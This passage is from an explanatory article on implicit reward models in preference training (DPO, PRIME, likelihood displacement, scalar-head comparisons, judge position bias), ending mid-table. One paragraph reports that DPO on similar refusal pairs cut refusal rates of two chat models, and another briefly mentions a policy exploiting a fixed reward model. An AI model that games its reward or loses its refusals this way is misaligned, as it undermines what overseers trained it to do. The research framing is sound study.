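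When Yuan and colleagues left out the reference model in both training and scoring, accuracy was still about 50%. Even before this training, the Llama model's own likelihoods reached 45.8%. These results qualify the case for implicit rewards because they show that dividing by a reference is not always necessary, at least when the responses are solutions to the same mathematics problem and the starting model has already learned from preferences.

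A model that scores responses well can still be bad at writing them. After DPO training, the reward model's own accuracy at solving the problems fell from 45.2% to 25.8%. The only version that improved at solving them, to 46.6%, was the worst at scoring among the four main variants.

### Implicit process rewards in reinforcement learning

In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used token rewards to train a model with a method called PRIME. PRIME starts with three copies of one language model. The first generates solutions, the second is the reward model and the third is the fixed reference. The reward model and the reference are identical at first, so every token reward starts at zero.

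In each round, the first copy writes several solutions to every problem and a program checks the answers. The reward model trains on these results and keeps learning as the solutions change, so PRIME does not depend on a fixed reward model that the first copy could learn to exploit. Each token's advantage has two parts. The first is the sum of the rewards for that token and the later ones, minus a baseline from the other solutions to the problem. The second is the result for the whole solution, minus the average result for the other solutions.

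Cui and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first trained it to imitate worked solutions, and then compared PRIME with reinforcement learning that used only the checked answers. These are average accuracies in per cent on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks:

| Training | Steps | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0 | 28.8 |
| Outcome rewards only | 240 | 36.9 |
| PRIME | 80 | 36.8 |
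| PRIME | 240 | 41.0 |
| PRIME | 592 | 43.9 |

PRIME took a third as many steps to reach about the same test accuracy. Measured by training rewards, Cui and colleagues report a 2.5-fold gain in sample efficiency. The fair comparison is at 240 steps, where the token rewards added 4.1 points.

Later results are less favorable. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that the training loss constrains only the sum of the token rewards. For the dolphin answer, the loss would be the same if the whole +1.0 fell on "Dol" instead of the full stop. The rewards for single tokens may therefore reflect formatting or other features that happen to accompany correct answers.

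Gao and colleagues tested this on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the errors in a solution. An implicit process model built on Qwen3-0.6B had an F1 score of 25.4, where F1 combines two kinds of accuracy in one number from 0 to 100. They then trained the log-ratio at every point in a solution, averaged over the tokens so far, to predict whether the final answer would be correct. This raised the score to 39.1. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the score rose only from 42.2 to 45.6, so weak token rewards may be a bigger problem for small models.

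They also repeated the comparison between PRIME and outcome rewards on four starting models. These are average accuracies in per cent on five mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows GRPO with outcome rewards plus their own version of the token rewards:

| Starting model | Outcome rewards only | PRIME | Rewards trained at every point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 34.4 | 36.3 |
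| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

PRIME leads by less than a point on the Qwen models and falls slightly behind on the Llama models. Its original gain of 4.1 points may not carry over to other models and training settings. The new rewards do better in every row, though they beat outcome rewards by only 0.1 points in the last one.

*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a related problem in conversations of several turns. In one example, after 20 updates, the total reward for each turn correctly identified the decisive turn, while the rewards for single tokens remained chaotic. Adding up the rewards within a turn makes them more stable but loses some detail.

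*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that the derivation no longer holds exactly for agents that use tools. When a model writes text, each token fully determines the next state, but a tool or website can respond unpredictably, which adds value terms that do not cancel. The log-ratio between a model after reinforcement learning and its base model can still be useful for scoring an agent's steps, but it no longer recovers the exact reward.

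### What a positive margin leaves open

A model that ranks a pair correctly by implicit reward has a positive margin. It is easy to assume that the model also finds the chosen response more likely than the rejected one, or that training has made the chosen response more likely than before. Neither follows. In these invented cases, each pair of numbers gives the log-likelihoods of the chosen and then the rejected response:

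| Case | Reference model | Trained model | Margin at β = 0.1 | Chosen likelier than rejected? | Chosen likelier than before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ocean pair | −10.0, −13.0 | −9.0, −13.2 | +0.12 | yes | yes |
| Both responses fall | −10.0, −13.0 | −12.0, −17.0 | +0.20 | yes | no |
| Labels swapped | −13.0, −10.0 | −12.0, −10.5 | +0.15 | no | yes |
| Rejected response gains more | −10.0, −13.0 | −9.9, −12.0 | −0.09 | yes | yes |

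DPO's loss depends only on the margin. When both responses become less likely, the loss is 0.60, compared with 0.63 for the original ocean pair, even though training has made the chosen response seven times less likely.

The property that matters depends on how the model is used. Scoring answers with both the trained model and the reference model requires a positive margin. Scoring without the reference model requires the chosen response to be more likely than the rejected one. If the model is meant to write good answers, it matters which responses gained probability during training.

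### Rankings that DPO rarely corrects

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often preference-trained models give the chosen response a higher likelihood than the rejected one. This measure, which they call ranking accuracy, does not involve the reference model. On the preference pairs in AlpacaFarm's validation set, four well-known 7-billion-parameter chat models scored between 40% and 42%, or 53% to 54% with length-normalised likelihoods. The raw scores are below chance probably because chosen responses are usually longer, which lowers their likelihood.

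These results are far below what the theory allows. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer the chosen response, perfect training multiplies the reference model's odds of the chosen over the rejected response by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 4,800, enough to correct any pair that the reference model ranks wrongly by less than 8.5 in log-likelihood. For the four chat models, Chen and colleagues estimate that perfect training would give raw ranking accuracies of 93% to 99%, the median over a range of $\beta$ values.

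They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. When the Pythia model's loss on held-out data was lowest, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Training had mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

This happens because training starts from the reference model, which may favor the rejected response. Let $c$ be the size of that preference in log-likelihood. Every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69, but the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once the margin reaches $\beta c$, so the loss must fall to $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. For the swapped ocean pair, $c$ is 3, and the loss has to fall to 0.55. If the chosen response is about 30 tokens longer than the rejected one, $c$ can easily be 50, and the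 loss has to fall to 0.007.

A pair's weight in the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.5 at the start but only 0.007 at a margin of 5, which the longer pair must reach before its ranking changes. Such a pair therefore has almost no effect on training well before that point.

This is strong evidence against using a DPO-trained model's raw likelihoods as a general score for quality. It is much weaker evidence about the implicit reward, which can rank a pair correctly when the likelihoods do not. Chen and colleagues also do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. In their DPO run with Pythia, ranking accuracy and the model's win rate rose together at first. Once the model had moved far from the reference, ranking accuracy continued to rise while the win rate fell.

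### Why the chosen response can become less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied the case in which the likelihoods of both responses fall. They call this likelihood displacement. The loss goes down, but so does the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses. Since probabilities add up to 1, some other responses must become more likely. Displacement is benign if these are about as good as the chosen response and catastrophic if they are much worse.

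It can happen even with a single prompt and one-word answers. Razin and colleagues took statements that a model should agree or disagree with, trained it briefly to give the preferred word, and then used DPO on one prompt. These are the largest falls in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen word | Words with a different meaning that gained |
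|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two words had opposite meanings, as with "Yes" and "No", the probability mostly went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

To compute word probabilities, a language model turns the prompt into a vector, $h$, and each word has its own vector, $W$. A word's logit is the product $\langle W, h\rangle$, which is larger the more closely the two vectors point the same way. To increase the gap between "No" and "Never", training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$. The subtraction removes whatever the two words have in common, including most of their negative meaning.

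Suppose each word's vector has only two entries, one for how negative the word is and one for how usual it is as a one-word answer. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, 0) and "Yes" (−2, 1). The direction of the update is (−1, 1), and one step along it changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −1, −3 and +3. If the three words start with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, they end with about 5%, 0.2% and 95%. The update widens the log-probability gap between "No" and "Never" as intended, but it also makes "Yes" the most likely answer.

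For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure from the same analysis, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the network's internal vectors over the positions in the chosen response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2.$$

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. To test the measure, Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The likelihood of the chosen responses rose in sets with low scores and fell further as scores increased. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

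Most worryingly, Razin and colleagues found that using DPO to teach two chat models to refuse harmful requests made them refuse less often. Each model wrote two responses per request, and a refusal counted as better than an answer that complied. The models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of the requests both responses were refusals. Training on these similar pairs reduced the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

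### Remedies

Razin and colleagues compared two ways to prevent this. One adds a term to the loss that directly increases the likelihood of the chosen response. The other removes pairs with a high length-corrected CHES score. Both prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate further. But the filtered data contained only 5% of the original pairs. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, and beyond that the refusal rate fell again. A developer who filters this way therefore needs to start with far more data than training will use, or with responses that differ more. Human-checked responses from a varied set of models caused no displacement.

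Displacement may also be harmless in many cases. DPO often improves how well models follow instructions, and Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that the displaced probability usually moves to acceptable responses.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, bring the strength of each preference into DPO, much as Llama 2's margin did for reward models. Their method, ODPO, requires the implicit margin to exceed an offset $\Delta$:

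$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-) - \Delta\big).$$

The offset grows with the difference in quality between the two answers, which can be measured by human ratings or an automatic score. An offset of zero gives ordinary DPO. An offset of 0.5 would raise the ocean pair's loss from 0.63 to 0.90, and training would push harder to separate the answers.

Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using several settings for each method. They looked for the runs that no other run beat on both positive sentiment and closeness to the original model. With 5,000 and 10,000 training pairs, all of these runs used ODPO, and with 7,500 pairs two thirds did. ODPO's summaries also beat human-written ones more often than DPO's did.

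An offset could help with wrongly ranked pairs, because it keeps their weight high until the margin is larger. It does not prevent displacement, because the loss still depends only on the difference between the two log-likelihoods, and both can fall.

With a small Qwen model, *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) found that the chosen response first becomes slightly more likely and then less likely, while the rejected one becomes less likely throughout. Stopping early may therefore avoid some of the displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that interference between pairs is one cause. An update on a single pair made its chosen response more likely, but updates from many pairs also affected similar responses to other prompts. The explanation by Razin and colleagues remains possible, since they saw large falls with only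 one pair when its two responses were alike.

By 2026, researchers were also changing the objective. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance from the reference model, and *ACPO* (2026) treats the chosen and rejected responses asymmetrically when training models that handle images and text. No remedy has become standard. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), published in September, still describes displacement as a critical issue for this family of methods.

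## Response likelihood against a trained scalar score

An implicit reward model and a scalar-head preference model can start from the same network and train on the same preference pairs with the same loss. They then differ only in how they use the network's hidden representations (its internal vectors), but several experiments have found that the scalar head ranks unfamiliar responses more accurately.

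A scalar-head model multiplies the representation at the end of the response, $h_{x,y}$, by a learned vector $u$:

$$r_{\text{head}}(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle.$$

The implicit reward uses the representation before each token. A matrix $U$, with one row for every token in the vocabulary, turns that representation into logits. For "Dolphin and shark.", the scalar head uses only the vector at the full stop, while the implicit reward depends on five vectors and the token that follows each.

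### Early evidence of a gap

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of model on three datasets. Two contain human judgements: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The third, UltraFeedback, contains judgements by GPT-4. They used Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B as starting points, and tested every model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. These are the accuracies in per cent, averaged over the three starting models:

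| Training data | Same dataset: implicit | Same dataset: scalar head | Other datasets: implicit | Other datasets: scalar head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Anthropic | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |

Neither method has a clear advantage on familiar data, where the scalar head won 52% of the individual comparisons. On the other datasets it won more than 90%, and Lin and colleagues report an average gap of 3 points and a maximum of 7.

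The other datasets differ from the training data in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately. They trained Gemma-2B models to judge summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. In another test, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had Llama 3 models write new responses. The implicit reward was less accurate in both cases.

There were exceptions. After training on Chatbot Arena, the Gemma-2B implicit reward was about one point better on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another set of chat data. The same model trained on Anthropic's data was about five points worse on Nectar and on Chatbot Arena.

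A gap of a few points can affect models trained with these scores. Lin and colleagues had a Gemma-2B model write eight responses to each prompt, used a score to pick the best and worst as a new preference pair, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. After two rounds, the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the scalar head's labels and to 11.1% with the implicit reward's.

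*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a wider range of reward models, more than 80 in total. The benchmark's main sections cover chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, and a further section collects test sets from older preference datasets. DPO-trained models did well on the main sections and badly on the older data. Tulu 2 DPO, with 70 billion parameters, scored 97.5% on chat and 74.1% on reasoning but only 52.8% on the older sets. RM-Mistral-7B, a scalar-head model a tenth of its size, scored 96.9%, 77.0% and 75.3% on the same three.

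This comparison is much less controlled than the one by Lin and colleagues. The public models on the leaderboard differ in size, starting point and training data, and some scalar-head models may have been trained on the training portions of the older datasets. The comparison shows that a developer could not safely assume that a good DPO-trained chat model was also a good judge, but it does not isolate the cause.

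### Whether a judge must learn to write

Lin and colleagues mention a conjecture from earlier work as a possible reason for the gap. An implicit reward comes from a model that can also generate text, and raising the reward of a correct answer means raising its probability relative to the reference model. A scalar head only has to recognise the answer as correct. If writing a correct answer is harder than recognising one, the implicit reward seems to have the harder task.

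In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning often produces better chatbots than training directly on the preference pairs. This is odd because passing the data through a reward model can lose information but not add any. The explanation they favor is that a model that judges responses is often simpler than one that writes them, and so easier to learn from the data. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among the response-writing models that are best according to some simple reward model.

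That may well explain differences between finished chatbots. Razin and colleagues, in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, show that it does not explain differences in ranking accuracy. Let $C(x)$ be the set of correct responses to a prompt. They call a score a verifier with margin $\delta$ if every correct response scores at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one, where $\delta$ is positive. Their Theorem 1 states that a model's implicit reward can be such a verifier even if, for every prompt,

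$$\pi(C(x) \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(C(x) \mid x) \cdot e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

The model can rank every pair correctly even when its chance of writing a correct response is at most a fixed multiple of the reference model's.

We can prove this by building such a model. We multiply the reference model's probability of each correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leave the others unchanged, and divide all of them by a constant so that they sum to 1. The log-ratio of every correct response is now $\delta/\beta$ higher than that of every incorrect one, so the rewards differ by exactly $\delta$. The multiplication only added probability, so the constant is at least 1, and the probability of each correct response grew by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

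The factor can be small, because perfect accuracy requires only that correct responses score higher by some amount. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the factor is 2.7. If the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the perfect judge built from it solves the problem at most about three times in a billion.

Razin and colleagues extend this to problems of growing size. They call a model an efficient generator if its chance of a correct response shrinks no faster than the inverse of a polynomial in the prompt's length, so a manageable number of attempts will usually produce a correct response. If the reference model is not an efficient generator, the trained model's implicit reward can be a perfect verifier without the trained model becoming an efficient generator.

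The theorem proves that such a judge exists, but not that training will produce it, so Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy because it only requires confirming that each step follows a connection, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding such a route in a large network.

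Each prompt described a network of ten points with at least one such cycle. The chosen response listed the points in an order that forms a cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that does not. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B on 1,000 pairs and tested them on 200 more:

| | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
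| Test accuracy | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles written | – | 0 |

The implicit reward was slightly more accurate, although its model wrote no correct cycles when asked for one per network. Ten points can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and each cycle accounts for only 20 of them. A model could therefore become several times better at finding cycles and still fail every time in a test of this size, which is the situation the theorem describes.

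This is strong evidence that a model can judge by implicit reward without learning to write. The task is artificial, but the mathematics experiment by Yuan and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since their DPO-trained model became useful for judging solutions while getting worse at solving the problems itself.

### What one training step changes

Razin and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how training on one pair affects the scores of other responses. They first assume that the hidden representations stay fixed, so training changes only the vector $u$ in a scalar-head model and only the matrix $U$ in an implicit one.

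Take a training pair with representations $h^+$ and $h^-$, and a new response with representation $\bar h$. For a scalar head, one step changes the new response's score by

$$\Delta r_{\text{head}} = \eta\, g\, \langle \bar h,\; h^+ - h^- \rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the pair's weight in the loss, which is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The score rises if the new response's representation is closer in direction to that of the chosen response than to that of the rejected one. The words in the response matter only through the representation. Since representations tend to capture meaning, a paraphrase of a good answer should gain along with the answer itself.

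For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over every combination of a token in the new response and a token in a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two representations by a coefficient. If $\bar y_k$ is the new response's token and $y_l$ the training response's token, the coefficient is

$$\rho_{k,l} = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = y_l] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid x, y_{<l}) - \pi(y_l \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) + \sum_{v} \pi(v \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k})\, \pi(v \mid x, y_{<l}).$$

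The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The next two terms subtract the probability of each token in the other's place, and the sum measures how similar the model's predictions are at the two positions. $\rho$ is positive when the tokens match, and tends to be negative when they differ but either would have been likely in the other's place. This is often true of synonyms, so training on a chosen response can lower the reward of a response that means the same thing.

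In an invented example, a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen response is "yes" and the rejected one is "no". The training data do not contain "sure" or "never". The model assigns the four words the probabilities below. One training step raises the logit of "yes" by 0.1 and lowers that of "no" by 0.1. For the scalar head, suppose the representations are (2, 1) for "yes", (−2, 1) for "no", (1.8, 0.9) for "sure" and (−1.6, 1.2) for "never". One step then moves $u$ in the direction (4, 0).

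| Response | Probability before | Change in log-probability | Change in scalar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes (chosen) | 0.5 | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| no (rejected) | 0.2 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| sure (unseen) | 0.2 | −0.03 | +0.07 |
| never (unseen) | 0.1 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Both updates separate "yes" from "no". The scalar head also learns to score "sure" above "never", because their representations resemble those of the training words. The implicit reward does not separate "sure" from "never", because the step does not change their logits and their log-likelihoods fall by the same small amount as the probability of "yes" rises. The coefficient is consistent with this, at 0.34 between "yes" and itself but −0.36 between "sure" and "yes".

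### When a theorem guarantees the gap

Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues generalizes this case. It assumes fixed representations, one-token responses, a small enough step size, and training data that both kinds of model can rank perfectly. The test pairs may have any prompts, but neither response in a test pair may occur in the training data.

Under these conditions the implicit reward is exactly 50% accurate throughout training. The reference model is the starting model, so all rewards begin at zero. As with "sure" and "never", training doesn't change the difference between two unseen tokens, so every test pair remains a tie, which counts as half correct.

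For the scalar head, the theorem gives a guarantee that depends on the representations. Let $u^*$ be the shortest vector that separates every training pair by at least 1:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle u, h^+ - h^- \rangle \ge 1 \text{ for every training pair}.$$

After enough training, the scalar head correctly ranks every test pair that $u^*$ ranks correctly, and possibly others. This guarantee can cover all test pairs if the representations of good and bad answers lie in consistently different directions, but otherwise it may be of little use.

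The assumptions are very restrictive. Real responses contain hundreds of tokens, most of which also occur somewhere in the training data. Developers also usually train the whole network, which adds terms to the changes that Razin and colleagues do not analyse. They also cite Im and Li (2025), who proved under similar conditions that an implicit reward can generalise well to new prompts when the responses are the same as in training. The theorem is best read as showing why new wording is a particular problem for implicit rewards, and experiments are needed to measure how large the effect is in practice.

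### Paraphrases of the training responses

Razin and colleagues first tested the explanation on short responses, this time training the whole network. For prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, they wrote four chosen responses that agree and four rejected ones that disagree. They trained both kinds of reward model on 80 prompts, starting from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and tested them on paraphrases of the responses.

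The scalar head and the implicit reward both ranked the original responses perfectly, including for 40 new prompts. On the paraphrases, the scalar head was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right in only 2.2% of cases for the training prompts and 1.9% for the new ones.

An accuracy of 2% is far below chance, so the implicit reward preferred the wrong paraphrase almost every time. This is probably because of the wording. Two of the four rejected responses begin with "My judgement", while the chosen ones begin with "A truthful reply" or "In my view", so training makes "My" a less likely opening. That would count against both paraphrases that agree, which begin with "My response would be", but not against those that disagree, which begin with "I lean toward".

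Different paraphrases might have given a less extreme figure. But the result still clearly shows the weakness, because the scalar heads were trained on the same misleading openings and still ranked the paraphrases correctly. The language models' representations already made this possible before reward training. A separating vector like $u^*$, computed from the original responses, correctly ranked all the paraphrased pairs for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% for the other models.

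### Chat and mathematics

The main experiments use longer responses and six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Razin and colleagues trained one set of reward models on 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. They used three random seeds for each run.

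For the chat models, the test of new wording used UltraFeedback responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. Razin and colleagues checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and found 39 valid. The new domains for these models were mathematics and code. For the mathematics models, the test of new wording used RewardBench's mathematics pairs, and the new domains were chat and code.

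The table gives the average accuracies in per cent, together with the average distance between the two scores in a pair, whichever is higher, in units of the standard deviation of all scores:

| Training data | Test | Accuracy: scalar head | Accuracy: implicit | Distance: scalar head | Distance: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5 | 60.2 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
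| UltraFeedback | New domains | 62.1 | 72.0 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8 | 51.5 | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| RewardMATH | New domains | 50.5 | 51.7 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The scalar head leaves a wider gap between the two responses in every row, which matters when the score is the reward in reinforcement learning. But the size of the gap does not show which response scored higher, and the scalar head's gap is wider even where it is less accurate.

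The results for new wording support the explanation. The scalar head reaches 68.7% accuracy on paraphrases, compared with 57.9% for response likelihood, and leads by smaller amounts on the translations. It is more robust to paraphrase, but its accuracy also falls when the wording changes.

The ten-point lead on held-out chat pairs is more surprising, because Lin and colleagues found a lead of less than two points on the same dataset. Razin and colleagues attribute their result to held-out pairs resembling the training pairs in meaning but using different words. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 pairs, fifty times as many as Razin and colleagues, which may explain the difference because a larger dataset leaves fewer words and phrases unseen. The experiments also used different models and values of $\beta$, so this is only a plausible explanation.

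Differences in fit to the training data cannot explain the gap, since both kinds of model ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly. Changing the step size or $\beta$ for the largest Llama model did not alter the pattern. Giving the scalar head the average of all the representations in a response, or training the implicit reward without a reference model, did not alter it either. These controls make it much more likely that dependence on particular tokens causes the gap.

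### Where the implicit reward does better

The advantage of almost ten points in new domains goes against any simple claim that scalar heads generalise better. The separate test sets give a more mixed picture. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Test pairs | After UltraFeedback: scalar head | After UltraFeedback: implicit | After RewardMATH: scalar head | After RewardMATH: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
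| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After chat training, most of the implicit reward's advantage over the trained scalar score comes from RewardBench's mathematics pairs. The two methods perform equally well on RewardMATH, which also tests mathematics. After mathematics training, the result on RewardBench's mathematics pairs reverses completely, with the scalar score ahead.

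The way Lambert and colleagues built these pairs may be part of the reason. The chosen response is a human-written reference solution, and the rejected one is an incorrect solution by a language model. A score that favors the style of human solutions can therefore do well, and one that favors the style of machine-written solutions can do badly, even if neither score reflects whether the mathematics is correct. Neither the 73.7% nor the 98.8% necessarily measures mathematical judgement.

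The code result is more convincing because the implicit reward does better after both kinds of training. In each pair, the chosen response is a correct program and the rejected one contains a bug. Both methods also give the two programs unusually close scores, as one would expect if the programs share most of their text. Sensitivity to particular tokens could help when a single wrong token makes a program fail. Razin and colleagues do not identify the cause, and say that other factors probably affect how the two methods generalise.

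Lin and colleagues also tested their Gemma-2B models on the reasoning section of RewardBench, which combines the mathematics and code pairs. After training on UltraFeedback, the scalar head scored 83.0% and the implicit reward 71.7%. Razin and colleagues found the opposite with much less training data. After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward scored 73.6% and the scalar head 62.0%. The evidence therefore does not support a general ranking of the two methods in new domains, and a developer would have to test either one in the domain where it will be used.

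### Later comparisons

The strongest results in favor of the implicit reward come from *RM-Bench* (2024), the benchmark on which Li and colleagues tested their endogenous reward. It compares scalar-head and DPO-trained models from the Tulu 2.5 series that learned from the same preference datasets. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Training data | Scalar head | Implicit reward | DPO model's likelihood without the reference |
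|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

The implicit reward outperforms the scalar heads by 2 to 5 points with all four datasets. Without the reference model, the same DPO models fall below the scalar heads. This does not contradict the control experiment in which Razin and colleagues left out the reference, because they trained their models to rank responses by likelihood alone, whereas the DPO models were trained to rank them by the ratio of their own likelihood to the reference model's.

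*RMGAP*, published in May 2026, reports the opposite result for the newer Tulu 3 models with 8 billion parameters. The scalar-head model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, and the DPO-trained model ranked 55.4% correctly. The scalar-head model picked the most suitable of four answers 39.3% of the time and the DPO-trained model 31.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. The two released models share a starting network, but differences in their training may contribute to the gap.

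The pairs in RM-Bench often differ in a small but important detail, and the benchmark varies length and formatting separately to test whether they mislead the score. RMGAP uses four answers with similar content in different styles, and gives the model a prompt that suits one of them. Both results fit the idea that implicit rewards are good at noticing a wrong detail and poor at recognising the same quality in different words. The code results also fit, but the idea remains a conjecture because the benchmarks differ in many other ways.

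Other work from 2026 builds on the gap without repeating the controlled comparison. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, citing theoretical analysis, reports that implicit rewards for single tokens fit the training data as well as explicit rewards but often generalise poorly. It links this poor generalisation to the noise from dividing one outcome among many tokens.

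Not every score that uses a token's probability has this weakness. Razin and colleagues also trained the same language models to say whether a response was good, and scored each response by the probability of "Yes". Under new wording, the results were much closer to the scalar head's than to the implicit reward's.

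## The probability of a verdict token

The scores so far come from the probabilities of a response's own tokens. The probability of a verdict token instead measures how likely the model is to call that response better. Rare wording and extra length no longer lower the score automatically, although they can still influence the model's judgement, as they influence people's.

### Comparing two responses

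For the ocean animals, the judge's prompt contains the question, the dolphin answer labelled A, the longer answer labelled B, and an instruction to name the better one by its letter. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.42 and "B" 0.28. The other 0.30 goes to tokens such as "The" or "Both", which would begin a sentence. Only the two letters are permitted verdicts, so one divides by their total:

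$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{\pi(\text{A})}{\pi(\text{A})+\pi(\text{B})} = \frac{0.42}{0.70} = 0.60.$$

A model that gave the two letters probabilities of only 0.06 and 0.04 would also score 0.60 after normalization. That score would be less trustworthy, because nine times out of ten the model would have written something else, and it might have reached a different verdict after a sentence of explanation.

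### Position bias

Suppose the two answers are swapped, so the dolphin answer is now B. A judge that responded only to content would give it 0.60 again. If the actual judge gives it 0.45, it has favored whichever answer came first in both orders, which is called position bias. The usual remedy is to average the probabilities from the two orders, which gives the dolphin answer 0.525.

Log-odds show how much the order affected the verdict. Let $d$ be the part due to content and $b$ a bonus for coming first. In the original order $d+b = \log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41$, and in the swapped order $d-b = \log(0.45/0.55) = -0.20$. Solving gives $d = 0.10$ and $b = 0.30$, so position had three times the effect of content. Converting $d$ back into a probability gives 0.526, almost exactly the average of 0.60 and 0.45.

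Averaging an answer's probability over both orders cancels the bonus for coming first, but it does not show which answer is better if the judge responded only to position. If a judge always gives the first answer 0.99, every answer averages 0.50. If an answer gets 0.99 when it comes first and 0.02 when it comes second, its average is 0.505, and a program that records a win for anything above 0.5 will record one because of a single percentage point.

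Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, measured the bias in three sizes of PaLM 2, a Google language model. The models compared summaries of Reddit posts, named the better one as "1" or "2", and saw each pair in both orders. Agreement with human labels is for the averaged verdicts:

| Judge | Picked the same position in both orders | Position it favored in those cases | Agreement with human labels |
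|---|---|---|---|
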